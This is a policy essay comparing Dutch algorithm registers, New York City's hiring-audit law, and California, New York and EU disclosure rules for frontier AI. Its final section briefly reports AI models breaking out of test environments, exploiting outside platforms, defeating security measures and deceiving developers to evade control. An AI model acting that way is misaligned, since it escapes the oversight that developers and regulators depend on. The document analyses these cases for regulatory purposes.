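The algorithm identifies parents who might need help reporting changes in their income or household, and more than 1,800 had accepted an offer of support by June 2024. If the office treated it as a risk-selection tool, the deadline for registering it had not quite passed. But 18 months after the country's highest auditors issued a public warning, the office was still using the algorithm and had not registered it, and no authority could penalize the office for the missing entry.

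### An unenforced duty compared with a promise

The Dutch ministries' promise to register their algorithms seems to have worked better than New York's legal requirement for bias audits. Ministries cut their backlog of unregistered impactful algorithms by more than two-thirds during 2025, while searches in New York found audits from a few dozen employers at most. Members of parliament kept asking the ministries about their progress, but New York employers reported to no one. Regular questioning may therefore improve compliance more than fines that an agency rarely imposes.

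The comparison is not a fair test, though. Ministers have to answer to parliament even if no law requires a register, while private employers don't answer to the city council. A register entry is also safer to publish than a bias audit, because an official can fill it with the algorithm's advantages, but an employer has to publish ratios that a rejected applicant's lawyer might use. And some of the Dutch backlog disappeared without matching entries in the register.

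Political pressure also did more to increase the number of entries than to improve their content. Members of parliament could count the algorithms a ministry had registered, and ministries registered more. It took auditors to notice that the entries left out the drawbacks. In New York, DCWP similarly saw that 32 companies had published audits but missed most of the problems the comptroller's staff found with them.

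Neither place has combined a clear legal duty with regular inspections, so critics who want stronger rules still have no successful example to cite. The closest example is the ADR's study of the *Algoritmekader*, in which auditors asked eight public bodies to show that one of their algorithms complied with data protection law. Only three could largely do so, and only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose. The auditors learned this by asking for evidence, which readers of the register have no power to do.

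## How faulty systems came to light by other routes

No reader of a register got any of the three best-documented Dutch welfare algorithms stopped. In each case, outsiders had objected before the system had a register entry:

| System | In use | Early outside objections | Register entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, run by the national government | Five projects from 2015 | The government's legal advisers in 2014, a lawsuit in 2018 | None |
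| Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model | 2017 to 2021 | The city's court of audit in 2021 | By March 2022 |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Pilot in 2023 | A council of welfare clients in March 2022 | Spring 2023 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because the first register opened seven months after a court ruled against SyRI. Smart Check is the better test, since Amsterdam already had a register when it began the pilot.

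### SyRI

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie*, combined files from the tax authority, benefits agencies, municipalities and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. The law allowed it to use 17 categories of data. A risk model gave points for suspicious combinations, and analysts reviewed cases above a cut-off before the government issued a "risk report" on anyone. The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

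A coalition of civil rights and privacy groups sued the state in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They had the text of the law but never saw the model. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the state would not show the model even to the judges, on the grounds that citizens could adjust their behaviour. The judges could not check the government's claim that SyRI was a simple decision tree, because they had not seen the model.

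The state lost the case partly because of the secrecy. In February 2020 the court accepted that fighting fraud was a pressing need, but ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life because it was too opaque and too hard to verify. The judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to poverty or an immigration background, and nothing in the law let them assess whether the safeguards removed it. They also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed so much data. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

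The government had to announce each SyRI project in the Government Gazette, but it did not have to tell people that it had processed their data or written a risk report on them. The announcements helped the claimants much less than the legislation itself, which was public and gave them something to challenge.

The judges refused to order the state to publish SyRI's risk models, partly because the claimants could ask for them in an administrative court. SyRI ended without the public learning how it scored people. A court can evidently stop a system that nobody outside government understands if the secrecy is unlawful.

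Privacy First, one of the claimants in the SyRI case, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit. According to Gemeente Nissewaard's *Functionaris gegevensbescherming over gebruik algoritmen*, the municipality realised because of the ruling that it had to be more open about its own welfare-fraud algorithm. It asked the research institute TNO to examine the software. The government told the Tweede Kamer that TNO had found the software could give different results for the same input, and that Nissewaard had stopped using it.

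### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Rotterdam's model scored about 30,000 welfare recipients on how likely they were to be breaking the rules, and the city investigated roughly the 1,000 highest scorers each year. The model used 315 pieces of information, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

Rotterdam's court of audit (Rekenkamer Rotterdam), which had access to the organisation, warned about the algorithm in 2021. Its *gekleurde technologie* reports that recipients could not properly see what part the algorithm had played in calling them in for a check. Some of the data, such as a measure of low literacy, could also produce biased results. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico’s AI* adds that the city had trained the model only on recipients it had reinvestigated, so any bias in choosing those people could carry over into the model.

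Rotterdam stopped using the model in mid-2021, before a 2023 investigation explained in detail what was wrong with it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished article by the journalists who investigated Smart Check, is therefore wrong to say that the investigation forced the suspension.

For that investigation, Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries. Rotterdam was the only city to hand over the trained model, in autumn 2022. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons but sent charts of the data in a web file. The journalists found the underlying records in the file's source code, where the city had accidentally included them.

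The journalists had the model and the records, so they could test how each variable affected a person's score, as Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes. For sex, they made two copies of the records, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Nothing else about each person changed, so any difference in the score came from how the model treated sex. They did the same for the other variables. Being a woman, being a parent, being young and having poor Dutch each raised a person's score.

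Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023) describes how Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient, entered her details into a reconstruction of the model. Changing the sex from male to female raised her score from a little over 0.4 to 0.51, and her final score was 0.643, which counted as high risk. The algorithm had selected her in 2021 for an investigation that lasted more than five months and found no wrongdoing.

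The journalists could not compare the scores with actual rates of fraud in each group, so the experiment does not show that the model was wrong more often about women than about men. But in the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% more accurate at finding fraud than choosing people at random. The code contained a test for whether some groups were over-represented among the high scorers. An official could truthfully have written in a register that the software included a bias test, although the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

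Rotterdam's register entry for this model appeared after the model had been exposed. *gebruik van algoritmes door decentrale overheden* (Leijten and Bruins Slot, 2022), an exchange of parliamentary questions and answers, records that the city had recently put a first register online with information about the model. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that it took six years from the model's introduction for the public to get a full picture of it.

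A cruder tool, the *fraudescorekaart*, stayed obscure for much longer. More than 100 Dutch municipalities used this spreadsheet and script over two decades to score benefit recipients for fraud risk. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores*, the tool's risk factors included working as a taxi driver and living in a low-income neighbourhood. Again, journalists obtained the tool and reconstructed how it calculated the scores.

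### Smart Check

Amsterdam wanted to avoid another scandal of this kind. Its Smart Check system was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, using 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. The designers deliberately left out sex, nationality and age.

City staff presented the plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its members persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but still opposed the project. In March 2022 they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They considered an algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the project.

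Two months later, the city's own analysts found that the model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse, at least by the measure the city had chosen. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* for the Amsterdam investigation gives the figures:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
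| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Amsterdam used the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged (17.7 ÷ 13.7 ≈ 1.3). By the measure in the third row, the same model disadvantaged Dutch applicants. So a claim that an algorithm "treats groups equally" means little unless it specifies the measure.

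The analysts gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, which nearly removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. Bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, but was hardly any better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

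Staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that some parties would rightly have criticised him.

The city's tests provided the evidence for this decision, and without the trial on real applications the earlier, reassuring results might have stood. The welfare clients had foreseen the danger and improved the design but had no power to stop it. Publicity seems to have mattered mainly because Groot Wassink expected it. Officials also knew that journalists were examining the code, because Lighthouse had requested it in early 2023 and the city had complied at once. The journalists did not publish until June 2025, 19 months after the pilot ended.

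Floridi's idea that officials behave better because "someone may be watching" fits this case quite well, but the people watching did not rely on the register. The clients heard about Smart Check from city staff more than a year before its register entry appeared. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who criticised it in a letter to the city, knew about it because he was informally advising the city on its AI systems. The Pulitzer Center reports that council members learned of it only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to begin the pilot.

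Lighthouse also found that the model was biased against parents, which the city had not checked. Correcting for nationality had made that bias worse. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent back totals. This required some trust, but it let outsiders test a system without seeing anyone's file.

Amsterdam's Algorithm Register still describes Smart Check favorably. The city last edited the entry, *Researchworthiness*, in September 2025. It lists Smart Check as out of use, but states that the model treats groups more equally than existing practice and judges applications better than staff do. These claims fit the tests before the pilot. The entry omits the bad results that followed, so a reader could reasonably wonder why the city stopped using the tool.

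The process was still unfair after Amsterdam stopped using the software. The city went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

### What Bits of Freedom had to request

In her requests to the ten largest municipalities, Bagchi asked only for impact assessments of algorithms that detect fraud or profile people by risk. The law gives them four weeks to decide, with a possible two-week extension. Only Nijmegen supplied documents in time, according to Bits of Freedom's *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities*. The number of algorithms that a municipality had registered was a poor guide to how it would respond:

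| Municipality | Register entries | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Nijmegen | 0 | Sent documents in time |
| Groningen | 15 | Sent documents late, after more than six weeks |
| Amsterdam | 66 | Sent documents three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Sent documents three to four months late |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Did not reply, then published documents after seven months |
| The Hague | 37 | Had sent nothing after more than six months |
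| Breda | 0 | Had sent nothing after more than six months |
| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |

Amsterdam and Utrecht were slow but helpful. They released by far the most assessments and offered documents on relevant algorithms that the request had not covered. Eindhoven first objected that the request was too large, then said a month later that it had no such algorithms. This made Bagchi suspect that it had wanted to refuse from the start.

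Bagchi could analyse documents on 11 algorithms from four municipalities. Officials had said, in the minutes of an ethics discussion about an Amsterdam anti-poverty project, that they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislation. Utrecht had justified a crime-prevention project by citing a general power to maintain public order, although the project used data on people's debts, schooling, relatives and contacts with the police. The Smart Check papers showed that 95% of applicants filled in the welfare form unclearly or incompletely. Bagchi asked why Amsterdam had not dealt with that problem first, since a clearer form might have made the algorithm unnecessary.

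Smart Check's register entry includes neither the 95% figure nor a legal basis, but it links to the data protection assessment, so a persistent reader could learn more from it than from most entries.

Information requests are slow and produce only documents that exist, and officials can black out passages. They also depend on the cooperation of the body that receives them, and Breda had supplied nothing. Follow the Money, whose journalists had exposed the city's unlawful fraud searches, learned that the city had ignored its own data protection officer and had continued the searches knowing it had no legal basis for them.

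### Lawsuits over hiring software

American job applicants have sued over hiring software without waiting for better audits. In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in February 2023, the plaintiff alleges that Workday's screening software disadvantages applicants because of race, age and disability. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to jobs elsewhere if the alleged discrimination originated in Workday's California operations. The case tests whether a software vendor can be liable as well as the employer.

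*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, relies on consumer reporting law rather than claims of bias. The plaintiffs argue that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, like a credit bureau, because it collects information about applicants from sources such as social media and turns it into a score. If the plaintiffs win, applicants would have rights under federal and California law to be told about the report and to challenge mistakes. An applicant could then learn what a company had recorded about her, which no New York bias audit contains.

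Mills reports no ruling in either case on whether the software broke the law. But plaintiffs whose claims survive can use discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data and give sworn testimony. A judge can enforce this. Plaintiffs could ask for applicants' scores, internal bias tests and records of how employers set their cut-offs, none of which New York's law makes public. However, courts often let companies keep such material confidential, so the plaintiffs' experts may learn much that other applicants never see.

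Published audits do not seem to have contributed to either case. Mobley sued five months before New York began enforcing its law, so he could hardly have relied on the audits that followed. An audit with good ratios might help Workday answer the race claim, but the city's audits do not cover age or disability. In the Eightfold case, the ratios are largely irrelevant because the plaintiffs do not need to show that the software treated any group worse.

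Audits may become harder to use in federal cases. In June 2026 the US Justice Department argued that federal guidelines on disparate impact conflict with the main employment discrimination statute. Under the disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for unequal results it did not intend, and an impact ratio gets most of its legal force from this doctrine. Fourteen state attorneys general replied in September that the doctrine remains valid and that they can enforce it under their own laws. Mills also writes that New York City's DCWP has issued its first real fines since January 2026, but does not name an employer or give an amount.

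### Whether the registers helped indirectly

Defenders of the registers could answer that investigators need to know a system exists before they can request its code or challenge it in court. This is a good argument in the Netherlands, where the freedom-of-information law does not require a public body to create a list of its algorithms if no list exists. A register provides that list, and Bagchi used it in this way.

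The argument does not explain how the three welfare systems came to light. The SyRI claimants worked from legislation. The broadcaster VPRO reported on Rotterdam's algorithm in December 2021, and according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had voluntarily given VPRO and Lighthouse some of the code. Lighthouse says it requested the material on Amsterdam's Smart Check in January 2023, before Amsterdam submitted its register entry. Nijmegen, which had nothing in the register, was the municipality that answered Bagchi on time.

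In some cases, other kinds of disclosure did come first. Amsterdam described Smart Check to welfare clients while it could still change the design, and it gave journalists the code before the pilot failed. Both groups had a reason to look closely and could ask for more information. In Rotterdam and Breda, and with the *fraudescorekaart*, residents were under investigation for years before anyone published a usable account of how officials had selected them.

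These cases may make the registers look less useful than they are, because journalists are drawn to scandals. If a resident emailed the contact address in a register entry and an official fixed a small mistake, probably nobody would write about it.

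## What the record implies for disclosure rules on advanced AI models

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information or send it to a regulator. The laws address dangers such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control, which are much greater than an unfair hiring score. But they still depend on developers to disclose honestly, on competent people to read the disclosures and on officials to act, which often didn't happen under the city rules.

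Few authors have used the city rules to judge the newer laws on advanced models. Cen and Alur drew the general lesson from Local Law 144 that auditors must be able to query a system themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, written by people who had audited hiring tools under that law, adds that auditors need public criteria and should reach a definite result, such as pass or fail. Most other parallels are inferences, and the newer laws' record is too short to confirm them.

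### What developers must publish or report

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, it covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone who releases one must publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as its release date, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also:

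- publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use of its models.

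A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. New York also requires large developers to register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules. California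 gave its agency no such general power.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. It covers model evaluation, security, risk management and whistleblower protection, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a technology vendor. Most of the safety information goes to the European Commission's AI Office, so the EU's rules rely less on public readers than California's do.

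| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | In force; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk |
| Who first decides whether the rules apply | The developer | The developer | The developer, which must notify the Commission; the Commission can also designate a model |
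| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who can seek or impose penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for registration failures | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, although DWT describes the fines as starting at that amount. That maximum equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that California counts as large. A developer that fails to register in New York can owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. New York City could in theory fine an employer more than that for one unaudited hiring tool.

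Both states' main penalty provisions apply only to large developers. A start-up that trains a frontier model before it has much revenue must publish a transparency report, but neither provision sets a fine for failing to do so.

The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump's 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and DWT calls the California and New York laws prime targets. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, has also raised fears that it would override state rules, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). SB 53 already does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

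### The first evidence from California

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made what seems to be the first public allegation that a company broke SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, Fortune (2026) reported. The dispute was over whether the model could work autonomously enough to trigger those safeguards. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this autonomy, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

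A watchdog compared a company's published commitment with what the company did and named a specific breach, which it could not have done if the framework had been private. The Dutch registers mostly lacked this kind of reader. This does not show that the complaint was right. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have become public in the ten months since. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called a breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company could "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

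*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, was published in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It scored companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Some of the fall may come from the questions and companies added in the 2025 edition. The scores provide a baseline for the new laws but don't measure compliance with them. They also cover subjects that SB 53 barely touches, such as training data, so a company could comply with the law and still score badly.

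By September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had decided that the state needed more than disclosure. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited apparent attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons, and AI agents that worked to defeat companies' security measures. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of a bill Newsom had vetoed in 2024, including a "kill switch".

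Newsom had political reasons to look tough, so his change of mind does not prove that SB 53 failed. Outsiders also cannot find out whether developers reported these incidents to the state, because the reports are confidential. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will produce annual summaries that anonymise and combine the incidents. Because there are so few developers, it may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous.

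### How the new rules compare with the city rules

The laws avoid some of the failures seen in the cities and repeat others, at least on paper:

| Failure in the cities | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU model duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations choose what the rule covers | Avoided for most developers, repeated for risk thresholds | Same, with a public list of large developers | Mostly avoided, since the Commission can designate models |
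| No central archive | Repeated | Partly repeated: the state lists companies but need not collect their public documents | Partly avoided, but most documents stay with the Commission |
| The measure misses the harm | Repeated in the definition of an incident | Repeated | Depends on the evaluations |
| Auditors depend on the firm's data | No audit required | No audit required | The Commission can test a model itself, but developers do most evaluations |
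| No authority looks without a complaint | Largely repeated | Partly avoided | Avoided if the Commission uses its powers |

A New York employer can put itself outside the hiring law by deciding that its recruiters give other factors more weight than the tool's output. A frontier developer has less discretion, because coverage depends on whether it used 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how its customers use the model. SB 53 also directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. If New York's council had considered whether outsiders could verify which tools "substantially assist" hiring decisions, the city might have a compliance rate today.

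Developers still make most of the important judgments. Each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its own models against them and decides which safeguards follow. Because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, it has a reason to write a vague one. The US Justice Department's relabelling of Accurint is a close parallel, because the department's own classification decided how much it had to explain. New York tries to limit vagueness by requiring a framework to describe the developer's approach "in detail", but someone will have to decide how much detail is enough.

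A developer can also change its framework, but both states require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This is better than the hiring law, which let employers replace an old audit with a new one without explanation. As the laws are worded, though, a company could loosen a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

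Developers publish frameworks and transparency reports on their own websites, as New York employers do with bias audits. Neither state law requires them to keep old versions online. This matters less than it does for bias audits, because a researcher can save the documents of a handful of companies in an afternoon. Researchers will also be able to find the companies through New York's public list of registered developers.

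Confidential reports are harder to combine because each state receives its own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share them through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help an official in one state notice a pattern in reports sent to other states, but it would not help the public.

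**What counts as an incident.** New York's bias audits can miss gaps among the top scorers, and the two states' definitions of a "critical safety incident" may have a similar weakness. Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt:

1. The theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so the developer need not report it under that heading.
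2. The thieves remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack. The developer still has no duty to report, unless the case fits another part of the definition.
3. The attack injures people. The theft now counts, and the developer has 72 hours in New York or 15 days in California to report it.

A report at the third step may help investigators, but it comes too late to prevent the attack. A separate rule requires a faster warning, within 24 hours, when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it also covers only critical safety incidents, so it may not apply before someone is hurt.

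Models that break out of a test environment present the same difficulty. In November 2026 California officials described dozens of recent cases in which models had done this and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If nobody was killed or injured and the damage was below the catastrophic level, a developer would have to report an escape only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke this, and had materially raised catastrophic risk by doing so. Many escapes may not meet all those conditions. The EU's code of practice is broader here because companies that sign it agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights.

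SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but does not require it to hire any. An earlier version seems to have required yearly audits by independent third parties, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegiPlex. The final law leaves those audits out, whereas New York City's hiring law kept its audit requirement.

Without an audit, the reader of a transparency report depends on tests that the developer chose, ran and summarised. Peljto and colleagues report a similar criticism of the EU AI Act by Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, who warn that providers can manipulate disclosure when they control what others can see. Their argument is about transparency in general, and nobody has shown that a frontier developer has manipulated its reports. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements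 were reasonable and made in good faith. New York City's hiring law has no comparable rule for the sweeping claims that vendors made about their audits.

**Regulators that look for problems.** New York City's DCWP mostly waited for complaints, and California's law is similar. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public, but it has no duty to look for unreported incidents. The public is also unlikely to know about an incident that happens inside a company.

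New York State has prepared more carefully. Its new office must monitor compliance, and large developers will pay its running costs, so it should be less able than DCWP to blame a lack of money. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration. The office is very new, though, and got its first full-time employee in September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

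The state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a separate unit in November to lead enforcement. Its other subjects include privacy, online scams, chatbots' responses to suicidal users and intimate images made with AI, according to StateScoop. These subjects involve victims who complain, and DCWP's experience suggests that such cases will take up most of the unit's time unless somebody reserves time for work on frontier models.

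Rulemaking power could strengthen or weaken New York's law. The state could require a standard format, with dates and model versions that readers can compare. But DCWP used the same kind of power to adopt the narrow test that let many employers decide they were exempt. DWT already advises large developers to consider negotiating a less frequent schedule, subject to state approval, for their confidential risk summaries. In California, developers may set any other reasonable schedule themselves.

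### The EU database of high-risk systems

The EU's planned database is more like the Dutch register than SB 53 because it will list high-risk uses of AI, whatever model they run on. In mid-2026, Peljto and colleagues still described it as a future database.

The EU database of high-risk AI systems would fix two faults of the city rules by making registration a legal duty and putting the entries in one place. But companies and public bodies will first judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk, and Dutch organisations have already given fingerprint software conflicting risk ratings.

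The definition of AI may leave out some harmful tools. In guidelines published in February 2025, the Commission excluded simple statistical methods such as linear regression and acknowledged that no exhaustive list is possible. Peljto and colleagues cite a warning by Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana that a definition without rule-based automation would exclude programs that score people or decide eligibility. A spreadsheet like the Dutch *fraudescorekaart* might not have counted as AI.

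The database's closed section, which covers policing and migration, is still better than no registration, since a regulator can read the entries and ask questions. But residents, journalists and lawyers exposed or challenged the worst Dutch systems, and they cannot read the closed section, so the regulator would have to do their work as well as its own.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The strongest reason to doubt that New York City's lessons apply to frontier developers is that these developers are few and well known. Nobody knows how many employers the hiring law covers, but anyone who follows the AI industry can name most of the companies that train frontier models and can notice if one publishes no framework. A regulator could inspect every large developer every year, so it would not need the random checks that Galdon Clavell and González Sendino proposed for hiring audits.

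Anyone counting models again faces an unknown total. A developer owes the public a transparency report when it makes a model available to others. If it keeps a powerful model for its own staff, perhaps to help build the next one, outsiders may not know that the model exists. The states receive confidential summaries of any assessments of internal risk, but the public does not. Bagchi could ask about some of the systems missing from a register because the press had reported on them. Outsiders may not be able to do the same for an unreleased model.

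Frontier developers also have no agreed measure like the impact ratio, so companies are hard to compare. If one developer reports that its model is below its threshold for dangerous biological knowledge and another reports that its model is above, the second model may still be safer if its developer set a lower threshold. An official measure would help, but the bias audits show that a simple figure can be easy to calculate and advertise while missing the harm.

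Past cases give little help with the gravest risks. A hiring tool may have scored thousands of people, so an auditor can count how each group fared. No auditor can count past catastrophes from frontier models in this way. Cen and Alur point out that an auditor with query access can test a system before release on situations that have not yet arisen, which is probably the best substitute. It has a statistical limit, however. If a model shows no dangerous failure in *n* independent tests, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly

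3 ÷ *n*

A model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate close to 0.1%. At that rate, ten million uses in similar conditions would produce about 10,000 failures. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but Amsterdam's Smart Check looked fairer in tests than on real applications. The city could stop the pilot and review the cases, whereas some failures of a frontier model might be irreversible.

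When tests cannot settle the question, a regulator needs to know which side has the burden of proof. Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption in a statistical test to a legal presumption. A law that presumes frontier models are safe lets a developer release one after weak tests that found nothing, while under a presumption of danger the same weak tests would be a reason to wait. SB 53 and the RAISE Act avoid this choice by requiring each developer to set and follow its own standard.

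Safety also gives developers better reasons for secrecy than employers had. A detailed report of which steps in making a pathogen a model can explain would help a terrorist. Both states therefore let developers black out passages to protect public safety, national security, cybersecurity or trade secrets. The developer must describe and justify the redactions where it can, and keep the full text for five years. Allowing redactions is reasonable, but neither law provides for routine checks that they were necessary. Dutch agencies' exceptions for fraud detection had the same weakness.

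Some of the methods that exposed the Dutch welfare algorithms are also unavailable for advanced AI models. Lighthouse Reports got Rotterdam's model through an information request, but private developers do not have to answer such requests, and California and New York both exempt the confidential incident reports from their public records laws. California's SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting whistleblowers. It forbids retaliation against staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover only staff responsible for catastrophic risks, so other engineers have to rely on other employment law. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

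### Proposals for outside verification

Several governments and one prominent developer have concluded that publication is not enough. Illinois went furthest in law. In July 2026 it required yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). California followed in September with SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

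These laws address the problem of weak auditors more directly than New York City did, but they do not settle what an auditor may see. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes an auditor who tests the system directly from one who checks the company's own tests and documents. It prefers the second approach, partly because people who run the tests may be poor judges of their own work, but concedes that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The hiring audits are a reason to require at least some direct testing of frontier models. An auditor who only checks a company's documents cannot easily discover a test the company left out.

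Audits also shift the question of trust from the company to the auditor. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* cites the scholar Michael Power's phrase for this, a "regress of mistrust", in which auditors need auditors of their own. California's registry is a first response. It would matter more if the state also assigned auditors to developers, an option the paper mentions, because auditors would then have less reason to please their clients.

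California's November report, written with advice from four outside experts, goes further. According to the Governor of California's summary, it recommends that the state set baseline standards, that companies undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and that officials be able to order a dangerous model shut down. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature has yet to turn these recommendations into law. The city rules most lacked a standard that a system could fail and someone with the power to stop it, and the recommendations would supply both.

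Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related proposal the same month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legislation that would require outside testing and place evaluators inside laboratories. Evaluators on site could see unreleased models and ask for tests the company had not planned, so they would depend less on a prepared file than New York's auditors did. But they would work beside the people they were judging, and New York's auditors found it hard to stay independent of clients they met much less often. The evaluators' independence would therefore depend a good deal on who paid them and how long they stayed at one company.

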